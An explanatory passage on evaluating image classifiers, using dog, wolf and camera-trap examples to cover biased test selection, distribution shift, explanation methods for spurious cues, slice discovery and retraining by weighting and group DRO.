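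*ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2016) proves that the errors move in these directions whenever the threshold for selecting test cases is below the classifier's cut-off. It gives the real examples of tax audits and insurance-fraud investigations, where investigators may use a predictive model to choose which returns or claims to examine.

Cook also simulated the effect on AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases. AUC is the chance that a random member of the class scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The simulated classifier had an AUC of 0.830 on a random sample of cases, but only 0.719 when tested on just the half it had scored highest.

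Selecting cases with another classifier can instead raise AUC. When an equally good classifier with unrelated information selected the cases, the first classifier's AUC rose to 0.936. In Cook's model, a non-member that the second classifier rates highly must usually look very unlike a member on the first classifier's information, because otherwise it would have been a member. The selected non-members are therefore unusually easy for the first classifier to reject.

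Cook proposes a correction that estimates how strongly the scores relate to the true classes while accounting for how the test cases were selected. It recovered 0.830 when the test cases were selected using the classifier being tested, but gave 0.854 when they were selected using the unrelated classifier. The correction also assumes that the scores and the underlying tendency to belong to the class follow a joint normal distribution.

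A simpler remedy is to label some of the rejected photographs too, since labeling only the accepted ones can't reveal false rejections. Suppose a dog classifier accepts 500 photographs and rejects 9,500. The engineer labels all 500 accepted photographs and finds 400 dogs, then labels a random 475 of the rejected ones and finds 5 dogs. She labeled one in 20 of the rejected photographs, so the classifier rejected about 100 of roughly 500 dogs, or 20%. The estimate is rough, since finding 5 dogs in the sample is consistent with a total of about 30 to 230 rejected dogs.

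Tests on wildlife camera images often involve another kind of selection, because the classifier receives only the animals that a detector such as MegaDetector has already found. If the test omits animals that the detector missed, it measures the classifier but not the whole system. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports both results for DeepFaune-SSA, a classifier of African wildlife. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of animals found, was 0.991 for the classifier alone and 0.916 for the whole system. Part of this gap comes from the test labels, because many detections counted as false were animals that nobody had marked.

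### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Camera traps are wildlife cameras that take pictures when an animal moves in front of them. Researchers have tested classifiers of these pictures at many new sites, and the classifiers' accuracy has varied widely. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* describes a model trained to identify 58 species using pictures from 18 American studies. The model was 96.8% accurate on its own data and between 36% and 91% accurate on outside collections.

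DeepFaune-SSA's average F1 across species fell less, from 0.991 on test images from its own source to 0.902 on outside collections. Its accuracy was similar in desert, savanna and woodland, which suggests the model did not depend on the background of any one habitat. Its most frequent errors were between look-alikes, often at night. For example, it labelled 90 images of spotted hyenas "jackal".

Kervellec, Fanjul and colleagues (2022) measured a much larger drop in *Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference about predator-prey co-occurrence*, a French study of lynx and their prey that includes figures for dogs. They trained a network on photographs from the Jura county and tested it on held-out photographs from Jura and on photographs from the Ain county. The cameras in both counties were the same make and stood in the same mountain range. The false-rejection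 rates below are for individual species, so a dog that the network labels "fox" counts as a false rejection.

| Animal | False rejection, Jura | False rejection, Ain | Precision, Jura | Precision, Ain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 16% | 65% | 78% | 77% |
| Fox | 10% | 47% | 85% | 90% |
| Chamois | 19% | 92% | 86% | 82% |
| Lynx | 5% | 11% | 87% | 77% |
| Roe deer | 19% | 14% | 67% | 67% |

In Ain, the network missed about 1,500 of 2,310 photographs of dogs. Precision for dogs barely changed, so someone who checked only the photographs the network labelled "dog" would not have noticed the problem. The network did slightly better on roe deer in the new area, so a move can cause large errors overall without making results worse for every animal.

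Despite these errors, Kervellec and colleagues reached similar conclusions about where lynx, chamois and roe deer live together whether they used labels from the network or from people. They recorded only whether each species had appeared at a site during a month, so one correctly labelled photograph could make up for many missed ones. The comparison was lenient, though, because the network labelled only the Ain photographs, while people labelled the Jura photographs in both versions of the analysis. The researchers also warn that the agreement might not hold with weekly or daily records.

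Researchers at Washington State University and Google made a similar comparison with pictures from Washington state, Montana and Guatemala. Conclusions from automatic and expert labels agreed in roughly 85–90% of cases, with some differences for rare or hard-to-identify species, according to *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (Washington State Magazine, 2026). The researchers' own summary, *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (The Applied Ecologist, 2026), says that the automatic labels showed many of the same links between species and conditions such as elevation.

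Santoro, Gutiérrez‐Zapata and colleagues (2025) found in *Essential tools but overlooked bias* that low precision and missed animals can substantially bias estimates of where species live, especially rare or nocturnal ones. A classifier may therefore be accurate enough to map common deer but too inaccurate to monitor a few wolves.

### The same camera over time

Test pictures from the right site can still be from the wrong season. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied 546 cameras that had each run for at least six months in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. They divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days or more, and tested models on the period right after those available for training.

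Researchers gave BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on a large biological collection, a list of the species expected at each camera. Without further training, its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others. Its average confidence at a camera only moderately predicted its accuracy there, so an engineer still needs labelled photographs from her own site.

Training on a camera's earlier pictures did not reliably help. The table gives averages for 20 cameras that the researchers chose to cover a wide range of initial accuracy.

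| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without local training | 75.8% |
| Standard retraining on all earlier periods | 53.2% |
| Retraining adapted to scarce and uneven data | 82.2% |
| The same adapted method, with training pictures from every period | 90.4% |

The last row is an upper bound, because it depends on training pictures from later periods that would not be available in practice. Jeon and colleagues attribute most of the gap of about 8 points between it and the row above to changes between periods. But standard retraining did worse than the untouched model at 214 of the 546 cameras even when it used pictures from every period, so time does not explain all the errors. The data were very uneven, with the two most common species making up an average of about 71% of a camera's images.

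Jeon and colleagues measure how much the mix of animals changes by adding up the absolute changes in each species' share from one period to the next, then averaging the totals over time. If dogs fall from 80% to 50% of the animals and wolves rise from 20% to 50%, the total is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Two of their example cameras averaged 0.12 and 0.77. At a camera like the second, a classifier's good result in June is weak evidence that it will do well in July.

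These accuracy figures omit some difficult cases. The researchers kept only pictures where MegaDetector had found an animal with a confidence above 0.8, and separately analysed species with fewer than 10 pictures in a period. The average gives every remaining species equal weight, so it does not estimate the share of all pictures that a model would get right.

An engineer who tests a dog classifier for outdoor use should include every season, score later months separately from earlier ones, and repeat the test after the camera or its surroundings change. A test run only in summer would include no dogs in snow or wolves in winter coats.

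### Wolves and dogs in current tools

*The DeepFaune initiative* (Rigoudy, Dussert and colleagues, 2023) reports separate figures for wolves and dogs. The researchers trained an early version of the DeepFaune software on images of 26 kinds of animal, including 7,096 images of wolves and 9,413 of dogs. They tested it on held-out images from the partners who had supplied the training data, then on images from five new partners and a Portuguese national park. At the new sites, they tested it on both single images and bursts, for which the software adds up the scores of pictures taken within seconds of each other.

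| Test | Wolves rejected | Precision for "wolf" | Dogs rejected | Precision for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original partners, single images | 4% | 87% | 7% | 94% |
| New sites, single images | 4% | 58% | 14% | 68% |
| New sites, bursts | 5% | 69% | 7% | 89% |

DeepFaune mislabelled about 5% of the wolf bursts at new sites, so it labelled at most about 5% of them "dog". Similarly, it labelled at most about 7% of the dog bursts "wolf". The true rates of confusion may be lower, because the model gave some wolves other labels. On the original partners' images, Rigoudy and colleagues found that it confused wolves with both foxes and dogs, mostly at night.

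Precision for "wolf" was 69% for bursts, much lower than one might expect from the rejection rates. Precision can be this low when wolves are rare. If a camera records 100 wolves and 10,000 other animals, and the classifier labels 95 of the wolves and 0.43% of the other animals "wolf", 95 of those labels will be correct and 43 will be wrong, so precision will also be 69%. Rigoudy and colleagues note that some users who study wolves would accept more false alarms to miss fewer wolves, since they check every reported wolf anyway.

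The test included only animals that MegaDetector had found with a confidence above 0.8. It also left out images and bursts where DeepFaune's score was below 0.5, about 4% of images and 6% of bursts. Predictions with low scores are more often wrong, so the error rates for all pictures would probably be higher. The test treated all dogs as a single class, so the 7% rejection rate could combine a very low rate for hounds with a high one for huskies.

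DeepFaune has changed since then, so the 2023 rates may be too high or too low for the current version. DeepFaune's *A collaborative project combining millions of images and artificial intelligence* lists 43 classes, including the golden jackal, another look-alike, and reports that predictions are right more than 95% of the time for many species.

Google Research's *Where wild things roam* gives overall figures for SpeciesNet, its worldwide classifier, on camera-trap projects kept out of training. The model found 99.4% of the images with animals. It named a species in 83% of cases and was right in 94.5% of those, so it gave the correct species about 78% of the time. That figure is almost no help in judging how often SpeciesNet confuses wolves with dogs, because if wolves made up 1% of the animals, labelling every wolf "dog" would lower it by at most one percentage point.

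## Finding what the classifier relies on

Suppose a test shows that a dog classifier rejects 30% of huskies but only 2% of dogs of other common breeds. The training sample may lack huskies, the model may have learned to treat snow as a sign of "not dog", or people may have labelled some of the training huskies as wolves. Each cause needs a different fix, and an engineer can't identify the cause from the error rate alone. She can investigate by explaining individual predictions, by editing photographs to see how the score changes, and by searching the errors for groups she hadn't thought to list.

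### Explaining one prediction with LIME

The explanations that students saw in the husky and wolf experiment came from LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. LIME needs only the classifier's scores and no access to its parameters. For a single photograph, the procedure is:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
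2. Make many copies, and grey out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are visible.

Let x be the original photograph, z an altered copy, and z′ a list of ones and zeros for the copy's visible and hidden patches. The explanation is the linear model g that minimises

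Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the classifier's score for the copy, and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is the copy's weight, where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit the number of patches in the explanation so that a person can understand it.

In the earlier husky example, the dog's build favours "dog" by 3 to 1, while the snow behind it favours "wolf" by 9 to 1. We assume that the image has only two patches, the animal and the snow, and that greying out a patch removes its evidence without adding any.

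| Copy | Score for "dog" | Weight in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and snow visible | 0.25 | 1 |
| Animal only | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Snow only | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The best fit is a score of 0.54, plus 0.18 if the animal is visible, minus 0.47 if the snow is visible. It comes within 0.05 of all four scores and shows the snow lowered the score more than the animal raised it. A real photograph might have 50 patches, and so over a quadrillion possible copies, so LIME tries only a random selection. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network.

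The result applies only to that photograph and close variations of it. It may also fit poorly if the patches affect the score in combination, although the engineer can measure how poorly. Hiding patches cannot explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", where the method fails because every patch is sepia. Grey patches can also affect the score themselves, since a classifier could mistake a large grey area for fog or snow.

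LIME shows where the important patches are but not what the model detects in them. If the husky's face matters most, the reason could be its colour, its eyes or the shape of its muzzle. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) describes a method that addresses this by showing examples. The method takes up to 60 photographs that a model puts in a class, breaks down the model's internal activations into six recurring patterns, and shows small crops from other photographs that match each pattern.

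To check such an explanation, they joined the six crops into one picture and ran the model on it. If the crops show what the model relies on, it should give the picture the same label. One network did so for 94.1% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and for 71.0% when all the crops came from photographs it had labelled as something else. With crops chosen from an earlier layer, the figures were only 56.3% and 30.0%.

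The explanation for the Alaskan malamute failed this check. Its crops looked almost the same as those for the Siberian husky, and the model's top label for the malamute crops was "Eskimo dog", at 37%, with "malamute" at 14%. Herdt and Otero Baguer then looked for patterns that separated malamutes from huskies, and the new crops raised "malamute" to 50%. An engineer whose classifier rejects huskies should likewise look for what makes the model output "wolf" rather than "dog", because an explanation of "wolf" alone may show only what the two animals share.

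### When nobody suspects the cue

An engineer usually looks at explanations because she doesn't know what is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in that situation. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on images of dog breeds, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

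They first confirmed that the models relied on the cue by adding it to images that a model had put in other classes and counting how many switched to the class paired with the cue. They labelled a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of cue and class.

They then compared explanations of the two sorts of model. Some explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the answer, much as LIME does (LIME itself was not tested). Others measured how much the answer depended on a concept the user named, such as stripes, or listed the training images that had influenced the answer most. When the researchers knew the cue, heat maps and named concepts revealed the tag and the stripes, but worked less well for the blur. On images without the cue, no method reliably separated the models that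 relied on it from the normal ones. Heat maps could also highlight a cue when the model did not use it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Some saw explanations and others saw only the classifier's answers. None of the explanations helped people detect the problem unless the researchers had told them about possible cues. Even then, only the named-concept method helped, and only when the cues were visible.

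Nearly all the students in the husky and wolf experiment noticed the snow once they had seen LIME's explanations, but that cue was easier to find. Snow is easy to see and name, and it was present in many of the pictures they saw. A slight blur is much harder to notice, and an explanation can't highlight a cue that is missing from the picture.

An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), also used dog breeds. It tested a model trained on pictures where each breed had its own background, and separately gave a normal model breeds it had never seen. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a dog-breed study with four such faults: unfamiliar inputs, wrong labels, a scrambled last layer and a spurious cue. For all except the spurious cue, users found the fault from the model's answers, not the explanations. Someone who knows dogs doesn't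 need a heat map to see that a husky labelled "pug" is a mistake.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) defend explanations against Adebayo's findings, objecting that the measures used to reach those findings are hard to interpret. On one measure of how well a heat map picks out a known cue, a perfect map scored 1.000 and a map of pure noise scored 0.965. They propose replacing the human user with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model being explained relies on the cue. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

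Cardozo and colleagues trained models to sort pictures of simple shapes. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and set aside 30 of each to test the second classifier.

| Cue | Heat maps | Most influential training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in the corner | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |

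The explanations therefore contained information about the cue, even though Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't perceive it. This is consistent with Adebayo's user study, which measured what people could find. But to use this method on a dog classifier, the engineer would already have to suspect a particular cue, because the second classifier learned from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to use one.

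Explanations are more useful for checking a suspected cue than for discovering an unknown one. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing an image that contains the suspected cue and explaining the score of the class associated with that cue. To check whether the model relies on snow, the engineer should explain the "wolf" score of huskies in snow. Explanations of huskies on grass could look sensible even if the model relies on snow.

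### Changing the background

A more direct check is to change the photograph and see whether the answer changes. The table gives the same invented model's scores for several edited versions of the husky's photograph.

| Photograph | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|
| Husky in snow (original) | 25% |
| Same husky on grass | 96% |
| Husky alone on a neutral background | 75% |
| Snow alone | 10% |
| Grass alone | 90% |

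Moving the dog to grass is the strongest of these tests because the animal stays the same, so the increase from 25% to 96% must come from the background or the editing. The test does not identify which part of the background matters. It could be the snow itself, its brightness or the lack of trees. Further edits, such as darkening the snow, can narrow this down.

The model gives snow alone the same 10% score whichever dog the engineer removed. This shows that the model has learned something about snow, but not that snow decides the answer when an animal is present. The model still accepts the pug from the earlier example because the pug's build affects the score more than the snow does.

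The husky on a blank background scores 75%, so its body is enough for a correct answer. A low score would have been harder to interpret, because it might have meant either that the model doesn't recognise huskies or that it handles any animal on a blank background badly, having had no such images in its training data. The engineer could distinguish the two by testing a few Labradors cut out of photos that the model normally accepts.

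Editing a photograph leaves traces, such as sharp outlines or light from the wrong direction. To measure their effect, a researcher can cut each husky out and paste it into a different snowy photograph. If this changes the classifier's score as much as pasting the husky onto a grassy background does, the editing is causing the change. Removing the animal creates a similar problem because the hole it leaves still has the outline of a dog. Covering the animal with a rectangle hides the outline but adds an unfamiliar object.

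Generated pictures avoid the outlines left by pasting a dog onto a new background, but the dogs may then differ along with the backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues used generated pictures for Spawrious, and they conjecture from the network's pattern of errors that it relies on backgrounds. Editing the background behind the same dog would test this conjecture more directly.

These edits don't remove cues on the animal itself, such as a thick grey coat that the model associates with wolves. If the model relies on such a cue, the husky's score will stay low on every background, as it would if the sample had no huskies. The engineer can recolour the coat, though this may also remove markings that legitimately help to identify the animal. She can also check unedited photographs of other grey dogs with thick coats, such as Norwegian elkhounds. If the model rejects those too but accepts white huskies,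 the grey coat is the likely cause.

For a large set of photographs, it helps to reduce the results to one number. Adebayo's check for reliance on a cue can do this without an explanation method. Suppose the model accepts 200 dogs on grass, then rejects 60 of them after the engineer moves them to snow. The switching rate is 30%, which is much higher than in a normal model by Adebayo's standard but much lower than the 85% they required of a model that relied on the cue. The model still accepts the other 140 dogs in snow, and the engineer could look at which breeds switched.

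### Classifying from blank corners

A cue can also be invisible to people. Cameras differ in their noise and colour, and these differences can reveal where a photograph came from even when its background looks blank. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes a test for such cues. A researcher cuts a 20-by-20-pixel square from a blank part of every image, often a corner, and trains a new network to predict the labels from the squares alone.

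On Yale Faces B, a face recognition collection, a network identified the person from a blank corner of the image with about 87.8% accuracy, compared with about 3.6% for guessing. On Kvasir, a collection of images from inside the digestive tract, the accuracy was about 30.8%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The same approach beat guessing on several collections of everyday objects. The problem was worst in collections photographed under controlled conditions, probably because small differences between photography sessions then correlate with the labels.

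This tests the collection rather than a finished classifier. A positive result shows that a network could get part of its accuracy from the background, but a classifier trained on whole images may have learned to use the face or the animal instead. A negative result doesn't rule out useful information elsewhere in the background, since a blank corner may contain none while the snow around a wolf's feet does.

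For dogs and wolves, the test would be most useful if the dog photographs came from owners' phones and the wolf photographs from wildlife cameras. With equal numbers of each, guessing would give 50% accuracy. If a classifier reached 85% using only squares of plain sky, the source of the photographs would be a strong candidate for a spurious cue. High accuracy on squares containing snow or grass would show only that the animals were photographed in different places, which the engineer could see for herself.

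Some images have no blank part, as when a dog fills the frame. For these, Erukude and colleagues propose transforming the whole image, for example by converting it into its component frequencies or smoothing out fine detail with a filter. These transforms affect the visible content differently from the hidden background signal, so changes in accuracy can indicate that the signal is there.

### Searching for groups nobody listed

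The edits above test causes the engineer has already thought of. Slice discovery looks for others by searching for a "slice", a subset of photographs that have something in common and that the classifier handles unusually badly. One method, Domino, uses CLIP to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, so that photographs with similar content get similar numbers. It then groups photographs with similar content, labels and predictions. For each group with many errors, it finds the words whose CLIP numbers are closest to those of the group's photographs.

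Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, argue that such groups often mix unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Their method, also called LADDER, uses a language model to propose what is wrong. It starts with photographs of one class, such as dogs, and translates the classifier's internal features into CLIP's numbers. It then takes the difference between two averages:

Δ = mean(correctly classified dogs) − mean(misclassified dogs)

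Δ represents what the correctly classified dogs have and the misclassified ones lack. LADDER searches a collection of captions for the 200 that best match Δ. From these captions, a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) generates a list of attributes that the classifier may depend on, with five test sentences for each. LADDER uses the sentences to divide the photographs into those that appear to have the attribute and those that don't. If the error rate without the attribute is at least 10% above the rate for the whole class, LADDER treats the photographs without it as an error slice. The language model receives only text, and it cost about $28 for all the experiments.

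One of the collections contained MetaShift photographs, which are sorted by context, and showed cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. For two types of network, the table shows the three proposed attributes closest to this known bias.

| Class | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dogs in motion, leashes, beaches | A leash, a ball, a car |
| Cat | Televisions, windows, beds | Beds, windows, televisions |

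For dogs, the captions that matched Δ described people walking dogs on leashes and dogs playing on beaches. The full list for ResNet-50 also included sports equipment and dogs carrying things in their mouths. These are all associated with being outdoors, which suggests that the classifier has trouble with dogs indoors. The results don't show whether it responds to leashes or to the streets and parks where people use them. An engineer could test this by removing the leash from a photograph but leaving the street.

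In other datasets, the attributes were associated with large differences in accuracy. A bird classifier identified 97.3% of flying waterbirds but 68.6% of those not in flight. A chest X-ray classifier recognised about 98% of collapsed lungs in patients who already had a chest tube, which treats the condition, but only 31% in patients without one. Accuracy for patients without a tube matters more in practice because they still need a diagnosis.

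LADDER can miss whatever the captions leave out, such as noise from a particular camera, but it can also use records instead of captions. When it used the records of breast X-rays, it found that accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and younger ones, and by 10 points between two ways of encoding brightness. It could use a dog classifier's records of camera, date and source in the same way.

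### How many of the groups are real

Slice discovery can produce groups that are accidental or that describe the wrong attribute. Suppose the engineer tests 50 attributes that have no effect on the classifier, and accepts any whose difference in error would arise by chance only 5% of the time. She should expect two or three false discoveries, and the chance of at least one is 92% if the tests are independent. She should test every proposed group again on photographs not used in the search.

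Ghosh and colleagues mainly evaluate LADDER by whether it finds groups they already know about. Their measure, Precision@10, counts how many of the ten photographs most typical of a discovered group belong to a known one. For each known group, the score uses only the best-matching discovered group. LADDER scored higher than Domino and another method, but extra groups don't lower the score, so a method can score perfectly and still report many false groups.

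One experiment gives a rough idea of what LADDER suggests besides the real cue. Researchers pasted a yellow box and a red box onto photographs of birds. The yellow box was on the left in 95% of the training photographs of one class and placed at random in the other. LADDER made five suggestions. One was the relative position of the boxes, which was the planted cue. Two others also concerned the boxes, and the last two were small birds and birds on branches, which the researchers had not planted. These two may still have affected accuracy, since some birds are harder to recognise than others.

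Results on ImageNet also need checking. For stethoscopes, accuracy was 95.2% in pictures with a well-known brand and 51.3% in the rest, and it was 93.3% in medical settings and 51.3% elsewhere. These groups probably overlap, so both gaps may have the same cause. The attributes for horizontal bars, a piece of gymnastics equipment, include "black ant" and "yellow flower", with almost the same accuracies as in the results for ants, which looks like a copying error in the paper.

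Yang, Lee and colleagues ran what is probably the strictest check so far, in which reviewers agreed with only 11% of GPT-4o's claims that a spurious cue had caused an error. Those claims were about single errors by a vision-language model, while slice discovery looks for groups of errors that recur across many photographs, so the rate may not apply to it. The result is still a good reason to treat a proposed cue as a guess until someone has tested it.

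### Trees that separate easy and hard examples

A method from 2026 finds groups without captions or a language model. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, introduce neural classification trees, which sort training examples by whether the model gets them right. For a dog and wolf classifier, the first round of training would use the ordinary labels. Correctly classified dogs would then go to an "easy dog" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard dog" branch, with the same for wolves. The next round trains the model to predict these four labels, and the branches can then divide again. If a branch has number ℓ, the rule for the next number is

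ℓ_next = 2ℓ + d

where d is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake. The finished model gives each new photograph a branch as well as a class, so an engineer can look through the "hard dog" branch to see what its photographs have in common.

The method depends on the model learning the spurious cue first. Suppose that a share ρ of the examples follow the usual pairing, such as dogs on grass and wolves in snow, and that the first-round model goes by the background except in a share ε of cases. Bayes' theorem gives the share of its mistakes that come from the unusual pairings:

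(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, unusual pairings make up 72% of the model's errors but only 5% of the examples. If the model relies less on the background, with ε = 0.30, their share of the errors falls to 11%. Most of the "hard dog" branch would then be ordinary dogs that the model got wrong for other reasons.

Garg and colleagues tested the trees on five collections and measured what share of each rare group ended up in the hard branch of its class.

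| Rare group | Share in the hard branch |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 82.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 74.4% |
| Blond men | 73.3% |
| Harmless skin marks without a coloured patch in the picture | 47.3% |
| The digit 8, scarce in training | 71.4% |
| Digits in an unusual colour | 83.7% |

These figures don't show what share of a hard branch is the rare group. The easy branch kept 92.3% of the landbirds on land, so up to 7.7% could have gone to the hard one. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water. If the same rates applied there, the hard branch could hold about 269 landbirds on land and 151 on water, so only 36% of its landbirds would be on water. If the two groups were the same size, that share would be at least 91%. Even 36% is far more than the 5% an engineer would find by picking landbirds at random from the training set.

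Garg and colleagues also looked at heat maps for a few photographs from each branch. The easy branches relied on the water around a bird or the coloured patch beside a skin mark, while the hard branches relied on the bird or the mark itself. The researchers warn that the sorting fails when the rare examples are easy to learn, and that very uneven classes can make it less reliable.

Wrong labels and missing breeds, two possible causes of rejected huskies, also cause problems for the trees. A wolf labelled "dog" will probably end up in the "hard dog" branch, because the model's answer disagrees with the label. The branch therefore mixes mislabelled photographs with photographs of dogs in rare settings, and a person has to separate them. A breed with no training photographs never gets its own branch, because the trees sort only the photographs in the sample.

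### Diagnosing the rejected huskies

Suppose the engineer has 300 test photographs of huskies, half in snow and half on grass, and the classifier rejects 30% of them. She has had the labels checked, so all 300 are huskies. The invented results below show what she might find under each of the three causes.

| Test | Breed missing | Cue learned | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies in the training sample | None | 200, nearly all on grass | 200, of which 80 are labelled "not dog" |
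| Rejected in snow | 31% | 55% | 30% |
| Rejected on grass | 29% | 5% | 30% |
| Rejected after a move from snow to other snow | 32% | 56% | 31% |
| Rejected after a move from snow to grass | 30% | 8% | 29% |
| Other breeds rejected in snow | 2% | 25% | 2% |
| Patches that lower the "dog" score most in LIME | The animal | The snow | The animal |

Looking for huskies in the training sample is the easiest test, and she should do it first. She has to search the photographs labelled "not dog" as well as those labelled "dog", because someone may have mistaken a husky for a wolf. If she only counts the huskies labelled "dog", she may conclude that the sample has too few huskies and miss the mislabelled ones. Ranking the training photographs by how much they influenced the classifier's rejection of a husky can shorten the search, since mislabelled huskies may appear near the top.

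Comparing rejection rates in snow and on grass then separates a learned background from the other two causes. With 150 photographs of each, a difference of less than about 10 points could be chance, so rates of 31% and 29% are effectively equal, while 55% and 5% are not. The two sets of photographs may also differ in other ways, such as dogs being farther away in snow. Pasting the same huskies onto grass rules out those differences, and here it cuts their rejection rate from 55% to 8%. Pasting them onto other snow backgrounds gives a rate of 56%, so the pasting itself has almost no effect.

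The background tests give the same results whether a breed is missing from the training data or its photographs are wrongly labelled, so the engineer can tell these causes apart only by checking the training photographs. A classifier that relies on coat colour would also give similar results on every background. The engineer would suspect coat colour if the sample had enough correctly labelled huskies but most were white or red, and the classifier mainly rejected grey ones.

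Causes can also occur together. If the sample has no huskies and most of its wolves are in snow, the classifier might reject 50% of huskies in snow and 20% of those on grass. Changing the background from snow to grass for the first group would lower its rejection rate to about 20%, still ten times the rate for other common breeds. The snow would explain the 30-point drop, and the missing huskies would be the most likely explanation for the remaining errors.

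## Retraining to reduce errors on rare groups

An engineer whose dog classifier rejects too many dogs of rare breeds, or too many huskies in snow, can retrain it on the photographs she already has if collecting more would take months. She can give some photographs more influence, change the training objective, refit part of the network or alter the images. How well this works depends on what she knows about the groups and, above all, on whether the sample contains any examples of them.

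### Weighting and resampling

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training photograph by its group's share of the dogs the classifier is used on, divided by that group's share of the training dogs. If rare breeds are 5% of the training dogs but 12.5% of the dogs the classifier is used on, each rare-breed photograph gets a weight of 12.5/5 = 2.5, and each common-breed photograph gets 87.5/95 ≈ 0.92. To calculate these weights, the engineer has to know which training photographs show rare breeds and how common those breeds are in use.

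If the sample has no rare breeds, the weight is 12.5/0, so no weighting can help. Weights also become unreliable when a group is very scarce. With five rare-breed photographs among 1,000 dogs, each has a weight of 25, and one blurred picture counts as much as 28 pictures of common breeds. Survey statisticians measure this problem with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For 1,000 dogs, it is 894 when 5% are rare breeds and 257 when 0.5% are.

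Resampling serves the same purpose by drawing rare-breed photographs more often during training. Rare breeds would appear in 125 of every 1,000 draws instead of 50. Averaged over many draws, the loss is the same as with weights, but the network trains on the same few pictures repeatedly and may memorise them. The engineer could instead discard common-breed photographs until rare breeds make up the same share of the training set. With 50 rare-breed dogs and 950 common ones, 600 photographs would have to go.

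### Why weights can lose their effect

If a model is too simple to fit every training photograph, the weights on those photographs influence which errors it makes. A large network can often fit them all, and then there are no training errors for the weights to influence. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs with different weights on the two classes. Early in training, the weights changed how often the networks classified images as dogs, but the effect faded as training continued. It partly returned when they penalised large parameters or used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did not restore it.

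A model with a single measurement x shows how this can happen. Let x be +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, and let the model convert the total t = ax + b into a score as before. Each dog has a weight of w and each cat a weight of 1, with equal numbers of both. Once the model classifies both animals correctly, it can always lower the loss further by increasing a. When a is large, a dog pushes b up with a force of about w × e^−(a+b), and a cat pushes it down with a force of about e^−(a−b). The forces are equal when b = ln(w)/2, so the boundary between "dog" and "cat" is at

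x = −b/a = −ln(w)/(2a)

Without weights, the boundary would be at 0. With w = 10, it is at −0.23 when a is 5, −0.12 when a is 10 and −0.06 when a is 20. As a grows during training, the classification of an unfamiliar animal with x = −0.2 therefore changes from "dog" to "cat", even though the weights stay the same. Penalizing large parameters or stopping training early keeps a small. But the effect of a weight of 10 then depends on the size of the penalty or when training stops, which the formula for the weights doesn't include.

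### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss on whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ the value of max_g L_g(θ)

Here L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g when the model's parameters are θ. Yang and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to preparing for the least favourable mix of groups, so the engineer doesn't need to know how common each group will be in use. The invented losses below show how the choice differs from importance weighting with the same shares of 5% and 12.5%.

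| | Common breeds | Rare breeds | Average in sample | Average in use | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.088 | 0.144 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.205 | 0.213 | 0.30 |

Standard training and importance weighting select model A, while group DRO selects model B. Group DRO keeps a weight q_g for each group. After each batch of photographs, it multiplies q_g by e^(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η controls how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g. When the loss on rare breeds has fallen far enough, another group has the highest loss.

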